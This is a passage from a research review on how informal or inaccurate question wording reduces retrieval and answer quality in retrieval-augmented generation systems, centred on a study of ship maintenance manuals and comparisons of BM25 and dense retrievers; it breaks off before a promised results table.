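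Perçin and colleagues avoided using models as judges because switching models can change the scores, and because running one costs more than matching strings. In Cao and colleagues' tests with one large generator, informal rewrites of MS MARCO questions reduced answer match by 20.72%, but reduced the score from a GPT-5-mini judge by only 4.05%. Answer match was just 0.18 even for the original questions, so it may have rejected many good answers before any rewriting. On PopQA, the two methods nearly agreed, with drops of 10.68% and 11.79%. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) found correlations of 0.61 to 0.84 between its measures of answer quality. These are high, but the measures could still lead to different conclusions.

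People reading the answers can catch problems that a single score misses. Rossi and colleagues sorted answers by whether they contained all the steps of the procedure, only some of them, or something unrelated, and noted when a complete answer had extra steps. A partial procedure may be more dangerous than an obviously irrelevant one, and a similarity score could rate it highly. But reading takes time and knowledge of the subject. The experiment produced 135,000 responses, and the researchers inspected only outputs from the best-performing model.

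### Finding the component that failed

A wrong answer to an inaccurate question may come from a retriever that missed the right chunk or from a generator that had the chunk and misunderstood the question. A right answer doesn't prove that retrieval worked either, because the generator may have known the answer from training. Perçin and colleagues separate these possibilities with two extra tests. In the closed-book setting, the generator receives the question and no documents. In the oracle setting, it receives only the right documents, as if from a perfect retriever. Invented results show how to read them:

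| Test | Correct, accurate wording | Correct, inaccurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 10% | 9% |
| Oracle | 90% | 88% |
| Full system | 70% | 50% |

Rewording lowered the full system's score by 20 points, but by only 2 points when the generator had the right chunk, so most of the damage probably came through retrieval. If the oracle score had fallen to 70% instead, the generator's reading of the question would probably be the main cause. Judging by the closed-book scores, memory can account for only a few of the right answers. If the questions were about famous facts instead of a private manual, the closed-book score might be 60%, and the generator would answer many questions correctly even when retrieval failed.

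The oracle setting is easier than real use because the prompt contains no wrong chunks. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, gave six generators one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower when the irrelevant passages were likely to mislead the model into answering than when they were easy to ignore. A loss that appears only in the full system could therefore come from wrong chunks that are more misleading, as well as from a missing right chunk. Examining the answers to hits and misses separately is one way to check. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* does something similar by reporting accuracy separately for questions with complete and incomplete evidence.

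### Do retrieval scores predict the quality of the answer?

If retrieval scores reliably predicted answer quality, researchers could skip the generator and report Recall@k alone. Three recent studies measured this relationship in different ways. Trappolini and colleagues built ten sets of five passages for each question and checked whether sets with better retrieval scores led to better answers. *Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) studied questions that combine facts from several documents, with room for only 160 tokens (short pieces of text) of evidence in the prompt. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 retrieval systems with several ways of generating answers, and measured how many of the required facts each answer covered and supported with a citation.

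| Study | Retrieval measure | Correlation with answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Trappolini and colleagues | nDCG | 0.24 to 0.75 |
| Trappolini and colleagues | MRR | 0.23 to 0.75 |
| Bala | Recall@5 | 0.31 |
| Samuel and colleagues, short questions | nDCG | 0.29 to 0.35 |
| Samuel and colleagues, requests for reports | nDCG | −0.02 to 0.14 |

The studies used different correlation formulas and answer measures, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. Trappolini and colleagues' correlations also result partly from how they scored responses. They counted a response as correct only if the passages included a relevant one, and half of their passage sets had none.

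The correlations are weak partly because nDCG and MRR give more weight to a high rank than a generator does. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) justifies MRR by stating that a move from rank 1 to rank 5 has a large effect on the generator. But when Trappolini and colleagues moved one relevant passage through a prompt of irrelevant ones, accuracy dipped in the middle and recovered toward the end, while MRR fell throughout. Precision, the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, ignores order, yet it predicted accuracy better than nDCG did in all 30 of their combinations of generator and dataset. For a question with one right chunk, this favours Recall@k, with k set to the number of chunks the generator receives.

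Even Recall@k can overstate what reaches the generator. Bala found that when the top five documents included everything needed, trimming them to fit the prompt still removed the answer text in 27% of cases. Some of those prompts still contained the answer in different words, and few systems have such a tight prompt limit. The average F1 was 0.61 when the answer text survived and 0.20 when it didn't. Whether the answer text appeared in the final prompt had a correlation of 0.50 with F1, compared with 0.31 for Recall@5.

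The type of request also matters, because a short question often needs one good passage, while a report needs many different facts, and ten relevant documents may all repeat the same one. Samuel and colleagues found correlations of 0.26 to 0.56 between answer quality and a version of nDCG that gives less credit for repeated facts. When they averaged over all report requests and compared whole retrieval systems, the correlation rose to 0.81 with a generator that searched once, but was only 0.29 with one that kept writing new searches to fill gaps.

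Other studies also found a weak link between retrieval quality and answer quality. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, measured how much retrieved documents improved the answer compared with the closed-book answer. This improvement had a small positive correlation with nDCG, but the correlation shrank as they added more documents to the prompt. In *mmRAG* (2025), BM25 retrieved more accurately than a dense retriever called GTE, but GTE led to better answers.

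These studies varied the retrieved text or the retriever but not the user's wording, so we can't use their correlations to estimate how many answers are lost when Recall@5 falls by a given amount. Perçin and colleagues compared the drops in retrieval and answer quality on reworded questions, and found that how closely they matched depended on the dataset and the kind of rewording.

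## What happened when questions to a ship's manuals were worded loosely?

The 2026 Fincantieri study measured retrieval and answers on the same reworded questions. Its manuals were private, so the generators were unlikely to have learned the procedures in training. The study followed an earlier project, *From PREVENTion to REACTion*, in which Rossi, Mariani and Riganelli (2025) built software that picked the two to four most abnormal readings from a simulated compressed-air system, put their descriptions into a standard question and sent it to a RAG system. They hoped retrieval would work even when the question and the manuals used different terms. A Fincantieri expert found the resulting procedures relevant to the faults, but eight fault scenarios were too few to show how much the terms mattered, which the 2026 study tested directly.

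### One hundred questions

Rossi and colleagues picked their 25 procedures at random from the manuals. All four questions about a procedure began "What should I do if" and went on to describe its symptoms. Each version represents a different kind of operator:

| | Names the document | Doesn't name the document |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate terms | Knows both the subject and the manuals | Knows the subject but not which manual to open |
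| Inaccurate terms | A beginner who has worked with the manuals long enough to know where to look | Knows neither |

Fincantieri's operators currently have to find the right document themselves and then search it, so knowing which manual to open helps them.

To keep the manuals private, the researchers considered only models that could run without an outside service. They tested six models, each with 3 or 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on four questions. Qwen gave three good answers, Mistral and Llama gave two each, and the other three gave none. Four questions is a small sample for choosing a model, and all six models are small by current standards.

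The main test combined the three chosen generators with three chunk sizes, three settings for how randomly a generator picks its words, and the 100 questions. Each combination ran 20 times with the full collection and 30 times with some or all of the relevant text removed, which makes 135,000 responses. Only 54,000 of the responses used the full collection, and all of them concern the same 25 topics. Repetition makes the results for those topics more precise, but it can't show how the system would handle other topics.

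### Where the right chunk landed

The first four rows give the probability that the right chunk had each rank, and the MRR and the share of hits can be calculated from these probabilities.

| | Accurate questions | Inaccurate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 34% | 10% |
| Rank 2 | 4% | 3% |
| Rank 3 | 1% | 2% |
| Rank 4 | 2% | 4% |
| Anywhere in the top four | 41% | 19% |
| MRR, counting only the top four | 0.37 | 0.13 |
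| Share of hits at rank 1 | 83% | 53% |
| Right chunk never in the top four | 5 of 25 topics | 7 of 25 topics |

Replacing technical terms with synonyms cut the hit rate by more than half. The share of questions with the right chunk ranked first fell by 24 percentage points, while the share with it ranked second to fourth rose by only two. Most of the right chunks that lost first place therefore fell below rank four, too low to be passed to the generator.

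Rossi and colleagues blame the many similar procedures in the manuals. For example, the procedures for installing the fire prevention system and for fixing its pressure problems both mention a loose or uneven pipe connection, and the procedures for faulty valves and for loose connections both mention leaks.

Replacing accurate terms with inaccurate synonyms made retrieval much less dependable, but it made few more topics impossible to find. The number of topics whose right chunk never appeared rose only from five to seven. Among topics with at least one hit, the average hit rate fell from about 51% (20 topics) to about 26% (18 topics), assuming that every question ran equally often.

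The same question sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, which is odd because a search over fixed vectors normally returns the same chunks every time, whatever the generator's settings. The most likely explanation is a difference in chunk size, because cutting the manuals differently produces different vectors. If so, an operator whose system has a single chunk size would get the same wrong chunks by asking the same question again.

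These figures are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't state which embedding model it used or whether the questions behind them named the document. The 2025 paper by Rossi and colleagues used a model called nomic-embed-text with much the same supporting software, so the later study may have used it too. The model missed the right chunk 59% of the time even when the question used the manual's own terms, so the collection was hard to search, the retriever was weak, or both.

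### Two verdicts on the answers

The jury consisted of three other models, Gemma, Granite and Hermes. Rossi and colleagues present the ratings as box plots and conclude that the results "do not strongly degrade" when the question is inaccurate or doesn't name the document. Accurate terms and a named document seemed useful to them but not essential.

The researchers then sorted responses from Qwen, the best of the three generators, by hand. A "wrong" response here is one unrelated to the actual procedure.

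| Question | All steps | Some steps | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, document named | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| Inaccurate, document named | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| Accurate, document not named | 44% | 20% | 36% |
| Inaccurate, document not named | 24% | 20% | 56% |

Loose wording seems to have made the answers much less accurate. When the question named the document, inaccurate terms made wrong answers more than four times as common. Leaving out the document increased wrong answers as much as using the wrong terms did, and an operator who did both got an unrelated procedure more often than not.

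These percentages come from small counts. Each is a multiple of four, which fits one response for each of the 25 topics. If so, the wrong answers numbered 2, 9, 9 and 14. The difference between 9 and 14 could easily be chance, but the jump from 2 to 9 is less likely to be.

Some complete answers also contained extra steps. When the question named the document, this was true of seven of the 16 complete answers to accurate questions and three of the 12 complete answers to the inaccurate versions. Nine answers in each group therefore had all the right steps and nothing else, so by this strict standard the synonyms did no harm when the question named the document. Counting wrong answers is a better measure, though, because extra steps may be harmless or even helpful, while an unrelated procedure during a pump failure is neither.

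The experiments with missing text give a clue to how the synonyms made answers worse. In one, the researchers removed the procedure from the collection but left the description of the symptoms. Qwen could then answer only by adapting a similar procedure or by guessing, and at least half of its answers to each version of the question were wrong.

| | Wrong, accurate terms | Wrong, inaccurate terms |
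|---|---|---|
| Procedure present, document named | 8% | 36% |
| Procedure present, document not named | 36% | 56% |
| Procedure removed, document named | 52% | 52% |
| Procedure removed, document not named | 68% | 72% |

Inaccurate terms added 28 or 20 percentage points of wrong answers when the procedure was available to retrieve, but none or four points when it had been removed, and four points is a single response. This pattern would be expected if inaccurate terms do harm mainly by preventing retrieval of the right chunk, though with 25 topics it is only suggestive. With the procedure removed, Qwen still gave all the steps for 36% of the accurate questions that named the document, so an answer can still be complete when retrieval misses the procedure.

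### Why did the jury and the readers disagree?

Box plots are part of the explanation, because they mark the median score and the range of the middle half and can hide a growing minority of failures. When 36% of answers are wrong, the median answer still contains at least some of the right steps. But a quarter of the scores fall below the bottom edge of the box, so that edge should drop well before wrong answers reach 36%, and the median should drop too once they reach 56%. The plots would therefore have shown the failures if the jury had recognized them.

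The instructions to the jury are a more likely cause. The jury had to rate how similar a response was to the reference, considering content and ignoring form, and the instructions described only the two ends of the ten-point scale. A wrong procedure from the same set of manuals can be very similar to the right one. Suppose the reference procedure is to restore the cable from the accelerometer panel, and the response recommends replacing the accelerometer. Both concern the same symptom and the same equipment, so a 6 or 7 for similarity would be defensible, even though an operator who followed the response would replace a working part and leave the damaged cable in place.

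Another similarity measure, BLEU, seems to have misled the researchers in the same way. BLEU counts the runs of words that a text shares with a reference, and they used it to measure the effect of removing procedures from the collection. Scores fell by less than 10%, and Rossi and colleagues inferred that the generators could still suggest the correct procedure in the vast majority of cases. But when they read Qwen's responses, they found that 52% to 72% were wrong. They read only Qwen's responses, while the BLEU scores covered all three generators, but Qwen was the best of the three, so the other two are unlikely to account for the difference.

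Short instructions can also make a judge more lenient. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models the correct answers to difficult exam questions and had them mark 600 responses as correct or incorrect. They defined leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Detailed instructions with examples lowered that share by 28.9 percentage points compared with a bare request. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but checking an exam answer against a key is easier than grading how similar two repair procedures are. The ship study's jury also had no examples and no description of what a 5 should mean.

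The researchers checked the jury against human scores on 33 responses before relying on it. They tried five ways of combining the jury's three ratings, and the best had a correlation of 0.69 with the human scores. (This was apparently the median, since the ordinary average reached only 0.59.) With so few responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.84. The 0.69 is probably also slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best of the five methods using the same 33 responses.

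In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) also tested models as judges that score RAG answers against a reference. They considered a judge further only if its scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, and 36 of their 54 models met this threshold. The ship study's jury would not have, although correlations from different sets of answers aren't strictly comparable. Han and colleagues also warn that a judge's scores can correlate perfectly with human scores and still be too high, for instance if the judge adds two points to every score.

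That kind of generosity wouldn't explain the disagreement, because two extra points for every answer would raise all the box plots equally and leave the decline between them visible. The jury would hide the decline only if it scored wrong answers nearly as high as right ones. The check could have missed this, since one correlation over 33 mixed responses doesn't show how the jury scored the wrong ones.

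Combining the three judges' ratings clearly cancelled some random error, since the result matched the human scores better than any single judge did, but it can't cancel an error that all three make. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they gave only about as much information as two independent judges, because they tended to be wrong on the same items. By Kohli's formula, three judges whose errors have the same average correlation are equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges. If all three models in the ship study rated a neighbouring procedure as similar to the right one, as the instructions encouraged, their median rating would also be high.

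The human inspection is therefore better evidence about whether an operator would get the right procedure. Its weaknesses are that the researchers did the reading themselves, without anyone from Fincantieri, and that the paper doesn't mention hiding from them which version of the question they were looking at. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain the difference between two unrelated procedures and nine. The jury's scores support one of the paper's stated lessons, that accuracy is "resilient to question-inherent variations", but the researchers' own reading contradicts it.

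### Vague terms and double conditions

While sorting the responses, Rossi and colleagues looked for features the failed questions shared. One was vague vocabulary, such as the "component" and the leaking pump already mentioned. Another vague question asks about compressed air leaks "on pipelines", which could be almost anywhere in a compressed-air system.

Their second pattern was questions with two conditions. One asked what to do if the compressor is off and its control shows the error message "Oil". Another asked about pump caps that leak while the pump is running. The retriever has to represent both conditions in one vector, and a chunk that matches only one of them may still score well. Even with the right chunk in the prompt, the generator has to connect the two conditions.

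Both patterns are plausible, but the researchers found them by reviewing failures. They didn't compare failure rates for questions with and without vague terms, so nobody knows how many of the failures these features caused. The questions about pipelines, the "Oil" message and the "component" all came from the accurate set.

### Would other operators see the same loss?

The researchers wrote the inaccurate questions themselves, which may be the most important limit on the results. Swapping technical terms for synonyms left the rest of each sentence intact, and every question kept the same opening. An operator in a hurry might misspell the equipment's name, describe a symptom in a roundabout way or leave out half of it, and would probably get worse results than the researchers did. Another might copy an error message from the screen and get better ones. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that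 their versions of a question may differ in difficulty in ways they didn't intend.

All the manuals came from one company, and they contain an unusual number of similar procedures. If the entries differed more from each other, the same synonyms would probably cause the system to miss fewer of the right chunks. Other researchers can't check this on the Fincantieri manuals, because the project's material is confidential.

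A stronger generator would probably improve the answers. It might flag a retrieved procedure that doesn't fit the symptom, or prompt the operator to specify which pump is leaking. But it wouldn't change the ranking, so the fall from 41% to 19% would remain.

### Showing sources, teaching terms and naming the document

The researchers want every answer to show its sources. An operator could use them to fill in missing steps and ignore extra ones, provided they include the right procedure. For inaccurate questions, the right procedure was missing from the top four results 81% of the time. Checking the sources might then reveal that something is wrong, but it wouldn't give the operator the right procedure.

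People also have to check the sources, and they often don't. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked fewer than a quarter of the references, yet they were mostly satisfied with the answers. A ship's operator has more at stake than a student reading about autumn leaves, so this small study may exaggerate how often operators would ignore sources. Sources that nobody opens can still do harm. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which sources seemed to make a model's answers more credible. People who checked the sources became better at telling when to rely on an answer, though some still relied on the answers too much.

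Rossi and colleagues also recommend teaching operators the main terms to use in their searches. The inspection gives some support for this, since accurate terms went with fewer wrong answers whether or not the question named the document. However, the researchers didn't test training. They compared questions that had perfect terms with questions that didn't, and trained operators' questions would fall somewhere in between. Training would also help least in the rare emergencies where an operator meets unfamiliar equipment for the first time.

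Naming the document reduced wrong answers by as much as using accurate terms did, and it may be easier to arrange. An operator could choose the equipment from a list, or the software could identify it from the console in use. *EngineTalk*, by Maas, Smit and Linden, describes a similar system for engine crews in the Royal Netherlands Navy. The system raises the scores of chunks from a document when the question contains keywords linked to that document's summary, and it adds word matching for specialist terms that the vectors represent poorly. The developers also found that it "helps immensely" to tell the system which ship the operator is on, how its engines are configured and how experienced the operator is. Crews who tried it agreed that they could find information much faster, but Maas and colleagues reported no accuracy figures because they found it too difficult to gather representative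 test questions.

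## How large is the retrieval loss elsewhere, and does it depend on the retriever?

The ship study used one collection and, as far as its paper shows, one retriever. Researchers who test retrieval alone don't have to generate or grade answers, so they can try the same questions on several retrievers. They have found losses from about 3% to more than 80% of the original score, and they seem to disagree about which type of retriever handles loose wording better.

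### Official and everyday words for public benefits

Americans who need help with food, rent or heating have to find rules that agencies wrote in official language. For *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, Sapru (2026) collected 51 passages, each stating one federal eligibility rule, and wrote 25 pairs of questions about them. In each pair, one question uses official terms and the other uses words an applicant might type, such as "my heat is about to get shut off" for a rule of the Low Income Home Energy Assistance Program. The correct passage is the same for both questions.

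| Retriever | Wording | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Official | 84% | 100% | 0.91 |
| BM25 | Everyday | 16% | 44% | 0.30 |
| TF-IDF | Official | 88% | 100% | 0.93 |
| TF-IDF | Everyday | 24% | 44% | 0.33 |
| Term graph | Official | 72% | 96% | 0.82 |
| Term graph | Everyday | 12% | 36% | 0.24 |

TF-IDF is an older method that, like BM25, gives rare words more weight. The term graph links words to the passages they occur in, and a passage can score through these links even if it lacks the question's words. The graph didn't help because Sapru built it from the official passages, so a term like "food stamps" that never occurs in them has no links.

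With BM25, 14 of the 25 needs were hits in official wording and misses in everyday wording, and none showed the reverse. If wording made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 8,000 tries. The 14 included questions about whether a college student qualifies and how quickly emergency help arrives. On average, the right passage contained 63% of the content words in an officially worded question but only 11% of those in an everyday one.

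The size of the loss depends partly on who wrote the questions. Sapru wrote both versions, and few real experts would match the wording of the rules as closely as the official questions do. Another writer's everyday questions might also be easier or harder. On the other hand, five passages picked at random from the collection of 51 would include the right one about 10% of the time, so the same everyday questions would probably do worse in a collection of thousands. All three retrievers depend on matching words, and Sapru calls the effect on dense retrievers the most important question the study leaves open.

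### Does a dense retriever lose less?

*STELLA* (Kim, 2026) compared BM25 with seven dense retrievers on NASA technical reports. For each of 500 passages, GPT-5 wrote one question containing the passage's technical terms and another that described those terms without using them. For example, "propellant" could become "a chemical substance that is burned to propel a rocket". The scores are nDCG for the top ten results, and the model sizes are in billions of parameters.

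| Retriever | Technical terms | Descriptions | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron (8) | 0.841 | 0.735 | 13% |
| Qwen3-Embedding (8) | 0.779 | 0.608 | 22% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral (7) | 0.751 | 0.568 | 24% |
| Arctic-Embed-2.0-L (0.6) | 0.785 | 0.558 | 29% |
| BM25 | 0.773 | 0.545 | 29% |
| mGTE (0.3) | 0.682 | 0.462 | 32% |
| BGE-M3 (0.6) | 0.764 | 0.492 | 36% |
| mE5-instruct (0.6) | 0.591 | 0.361 | 39% |

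The three large models lost a smaller share than BM25, while the four small ones lost about as much or more. Dense retrievers therefore do not always handle missing terms better than BM25. Kim attributes Nemotron's lead to its size and to an architecture that represents each word using the words on both sides of it. But the models also differ in their training, and seven models are too few to separate the effects of size, architecture and training.

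BM25 lost far less in Kim's test than in the synonym test by Weller and colleagues, whose questions had only one informative word each. GPT-5 based its descriptions on the passage and the text around it, so Kim's questions may still have contained other words that BM25 could match. An engineer who had forgotten a term would probably describe it less precisely. Kim also used only passages with at least five technical terms, which makes the accurate questions unusually easy to match by word.

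Questions about definitions and principles were the hardest to answer from a description, and even Nemotron scored only 0.532 on them. Yet people who don't know a term are likely to ask what the thing is and how it works.

### Farmers' questions in Bengali

A study of farming advice in Bangladesh seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Where Does Retrieval Fail?*, Reza, Maria and Nimi (2026) split 284 official publications into 2,882 chunks and tested retrieval on 900 questions. The figures below are Recall@10.

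| Retriever | Farmers' questions (300) | Safety questions (200) | Questions built from extracted facts (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (Gemini) | 0.093 | 0.970 | 0.489 |
| BM25 | 0.523 | 0.539 | 0.478 |
| ColBERT | 0.210 | 0.675 | 0.600 |

ColBERT is a variant of dense retrieval that keeps a vector for every token instead of one for the whole chunk. It matches each token of the question with the closest token in the chunk.

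The farmers' questions are colloquial and describe what a farmer can see. One farmer asks what to do about chickpea plants whose leaves are turning yellow and drooping, but doesn't name wilt disease, the subject of the right chunk. Only 3.5% of the crops, diseases, chemicals and other things named in the right chunks appear word for word in the farmers' questions. The safety questions, about matters such as pesticide doses, use exact product codes and crop variety names.

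The farmers' questions differ from the safety questions in content as well as register, so Reza and colleagues' design can't support their claim that register alone accounts for the dense retriever's fall from 0.970 to 0.093. The dose of a named pesticide is easy to look up in any register, while yellow leaves can have many causes. The researchers also dropped 100 of the original 400 farmers' questions because the annotators couldn't agree on the right chunk, so some of the remaining ones may be ambiguous too.

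Harder questions should have hurt BM25 as well, but its score barely changed. One likely reason is that this version, unlike the usual one, counted pairs of adjacent characters as well as whole words. In English, for example, "yellowing" and "yellowed" share the pairs "ye", "el", "ll", "lo" and "ow", so a chunk with one form would still partly match a question with the other. A word-only BM25 might have done much worse on the farmers' questions, but the study didn't test one. Character pairs may also explain why BM25 missed almost half of the safety questions even though they contained exact codes, since common pairs raise the scores of many wrong chunks.

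The scoring was also strict, counting a result as a hit only if it was the exact chunk the annotators had chosen. The collection includes handbooks, manuals and guides spanning 25 years, and several may give sound advice on the same symptom. A dense retriever got no credit for finding another good chunk. The same rule applied to BM25, so strict scoring explains the difference only if the dense retriever found more of these alternatives, which the study didn't check.

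The published scores are also not quite consistent with each other. If each question has only one correct chunk, the dense retriever's overall Recall@1 of 0.320 and Recall@10 of 0.464 mean that its MRR can be at most about 0.44, but the paper reports 0.514. Either some questions have several correct chunks or the measures count hits differently.

Kim's study is better evidence about which retrievers tolerate loose wording, because both versions of a question have the same target passage. It suggests that large, recent embedding models lose less than BM25, at least in English. The farming study shows that a dense retriever can fail almost completely for one group of users while its average looks acceptable. Bengali may partly explain this result. When Reza and colleagues translated all the questions and chunks into English, the dense retriever scored 0.442 and BM25 scored 0.384, but they don't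 give separate English figures for the farmers.

### Typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases

Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021) measured the effects of smaller changes before most of these embedding models existed. Their paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, started with searches that many people had written for the same need. In a sample of pairs, 43% of the differences changed the meaning, by making the search broader or narrower or moving to another aspect of the subject. The researchers set these aside and used software to imitate the rest: rephrasing, reordering words, and cutting a question down to keywords. They also added misspellings.

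Across seven ranking methods, the rewrites lowered nDCG by about 20% on average. On a set of 43 searches, misspellings lowered it by 0.25 on average, paraphrases and synonyms by 0.08, and changes of word order by less than 0.01. The 0.08 is too low because the researchers replaced rewrites that had changed the meaning, such as "blackness energy" for "dark energy", with the original search, which counts as no loss. Synonyms from the dictionary WordNet gave only 16 valid rewrites. Dividing BM25's total loss from these synonyms by 16 gives 0.35 per search, more than it lost from misspellings. These results can't be used to compare BM25 with dense retrieval, because the neural models only reordered BM25's top 100 results.

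Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, made that comparison for typing errors. They put one error into each of nearly 7,000 searches from MS MARCO and measured MRR for the top ten results.

| Retriever | No error | One error | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.187 | 0.095 | 49% |
| Basic dense retriever | 0.325 | 0.136 | 58% |
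| ANCE (dense) | 0.330 | 0.200 | 39% |
| TCT-ColBERTv2 (dense) | 0.358 | 0.199 | 44% |
| Dense retriever trained for errors | 0.325 | 0.263 | 19% |

One wrong letter reduced the dense retrievers' scores so much because of how they split words into tokens. BERT, the network they used, keeps "information" as one token but breaks "infromation" into "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion". A single error usually changed two or three tokens in searches that averaged only seven. Zhuang and Zuccon reduced the loss to 19% by using a model that builds each word from its characters and training it to score passages the same way with and without the error. Even the basic dense retriever scored higher than BM25 on the misspelt searches, although it lost a larger share of its original score.

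Newer embedding models have improved much more on typing errors than on synonyms. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tested eight dense retrievers, most built from large language models. On MS MARCO, typing errors reduced nDCG by about 42% for the older Contriever model, but by only 6% to 12% for Qwen3, Linq and GTE. Synonyms reduced it by 22% to 27% and paraphrases by 13% to 20%, with much less difference between old and new models. Two recent models specialized for reasoning still lost about 27% with typing errors.

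Some of the measured synonym loss probably comes from invalid synonyms. Li and colleagues picked synonyms with two automatic methods that Penha and colleagues had earlier checked by hand, finding about half of the rewrites invalid. One published example changes "come out" to "arriving out" in a question about an iPhone's release. A person would rarely write that, and a retriever that handles it badly may still cope with a sensible synonym.

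*Lost in Decoding?* (2026) applied the same kinds of change to generative retrieval, in which a model writes the identifier of a passage instead of comparing vectors, and found that retrieval also got worse. On one test set, nDCG fell by 32% with misspellings, 21% with synonyms and 11% with paraphrases.

### What makes the loss larger or smaller?

The same change seems to reduce retrieval quality more when the question is short. Paraphrasing lowered the performance of Li and colleagues' models by only about 3% on HotpotQA, where questions average 17.6 words, compared with 6 on MS MARCO. Replacing one word in six removes a much larger share of the information the retriever can use than replacing one in 17. Li and colleagues offer length as only part of the explanation because the datasets also differ in other ways. Still, the result suggests that inaccurate wording does less harm when an operator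 types a full sentence than when they type two keywords.

The subject area also matters, but results differ even within law. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that dense retrieval consistently beat BM25 on questions about Korean statutes, which it attributes to users and statutes using different words. *When Rules Learn* (2026), however, reports that BM25 had higher average recall for Chinese court cases than three embedding models, two of them trained further on legal text. BM25 also beat off-the-shelf dense models on four of seven measures in *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025), which searched decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Lawyers looking for precedents may already use the courts' vocabulary, which would favour BM25. None of these tests compared two wordings of the same question, so they don't show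 which retriever loses less when the wording changes.

Medicine has a similar gap between lay and professional terms. *ModernBERT + ColBERT* (2025) gives the example of searching for "stroke" when papers use the term "cerebrovascular accident", but it doesn't measure how much such mismatches worsen retrieval.

Similarity among the documents may matter as much as their field. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) built four similarly sized collections of 3,218 to 4,090 chunks each. Their questions each needed one to four facts, and they measured coverage, the share of the needed information that the retriever found in its top ten results.

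| Collection | Average similarity of chunks | Facts that also occur in another chunk | Coverage, BM25 | Coverage, OpenAI dense retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 8.8% | 1.4% | 65% | 93% |
| Patents | 29.0% | 49.7% | 76% | 82% |
| Company finance | 35.1% | 63.2% | 60% | 68% |
| US federal law | 40.7% | 25.1% | 49% | 61% |

The dense retriever led BM25 by 28 percentage points on Wikipedia, but by only 6 to 12 in the three specialist collections. Similarity between chunks may not be the whole reason, since the questions also differ between collections, and BM25 did better on patents than on Wikipedia. Cho and Lee also didn't reword their questions. But similar chunks get similar scores, so the same synonym is likely to cause more misses among patents or ship's manuals than among Wikipedia articles.

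The repeated facts also affect the size of the measured loss. Cho and Lee accepted any chunk that contained the needed fact. If they had accepted only one chunk, as the farming study did, many of their hits would have counted as misses.

A retriever's settings can matter more than its type. Reza and colleagues used an embedding service that lets the developer specify whether a text is a question or a document. When they instead chose a general setting for comparing sentences, Recall@10 over all 900 questions fell from 0.464 to 0.063. Reducing ColBERT's limit from 512 to 128 tokens per chunk lowered its score from 0.487 to 0.376, which put it behind a dense retriever that it had outscored at the higher limit.

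The choice of embedding model made an even larger difference: Recall@10 ranged from 0.005 to 0.464 across six models. BGE-M3 scored 0.408 and the much larger Qwen3 model only 0.241, although Qwen3 had done better than BGE-M3 on Kim's aerospace descriptions. A company choosing a retriever would therefore learn more from testing questions in both official and everyday wording on its own documents than from another field's ranking of models.

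## How does the error travel from the question to the answer?

When a reworded question pushes the right chunk out of the top k, the user is worse off only if the answer gets worse. The system uses the question in both the search and the prompt, so the wording can make the answer worse by changing which chunks the generator receives or how it processes the prompt. A better retriever can fix only the first problem.

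### Separating the two routes

The most direct test would use one wording for the search and another in the prompt. These are invented results for such a test:

| Wording used for the search | Correct, accurate wording in the prompt | Correct, inaccurate wording in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 70% | 66% |
| Inaccurate | 53% | 50% |

Changing the question's wording only in the search lowers accuracy by 17 or 16 percentage points, depending on the wording in the prompt. Changing it only in the prompt lowers accuracy by 4 or 3 points. Changing both lowers accuracy by 20 points, slightly less than 17 plus 4, because a generator given the wrong chunks already answers fewer questions correctly, so the prompt change has fewer correct answers to affect.

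Researchers have mostly used the closed-book setting, where the generator gets no documents, and the oracle setting, where it gets the correct ones. Any loss in the oracle setting must therefore come from how the generator reads the question.

### Which questions lose their answers?

Perçin and colleagues built 12 systems by pairing each of four retrievers with each of three generators of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two retrievers were dense (BGE and Contriever), and two were versions of BM25. The questions came from Natural Questions; HotpotQA, where an answer combines facts from several Wikipedia passages; and BioASQ, a biomedical set with a collection of 14.9 million documents. The researchers changed each question in five ways: they padded it, made it more formal, made it ambiguous, or put typing errors in 10% or 25% of its words.

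For every reworded question, they calculated how much Recall@5 and the answer score had changed from the original, and then correlated the two changes. A high correlation means that answers tend to get worse on the same questions where retrieval gets worse. They repeated the calculation with the change in the oracle score in place of the change in retrieval. A high correlation there means that answers tend to get worse on questions that the generator misreads even with the right documents. These are the results for BGE with the generator Llama 3.1:

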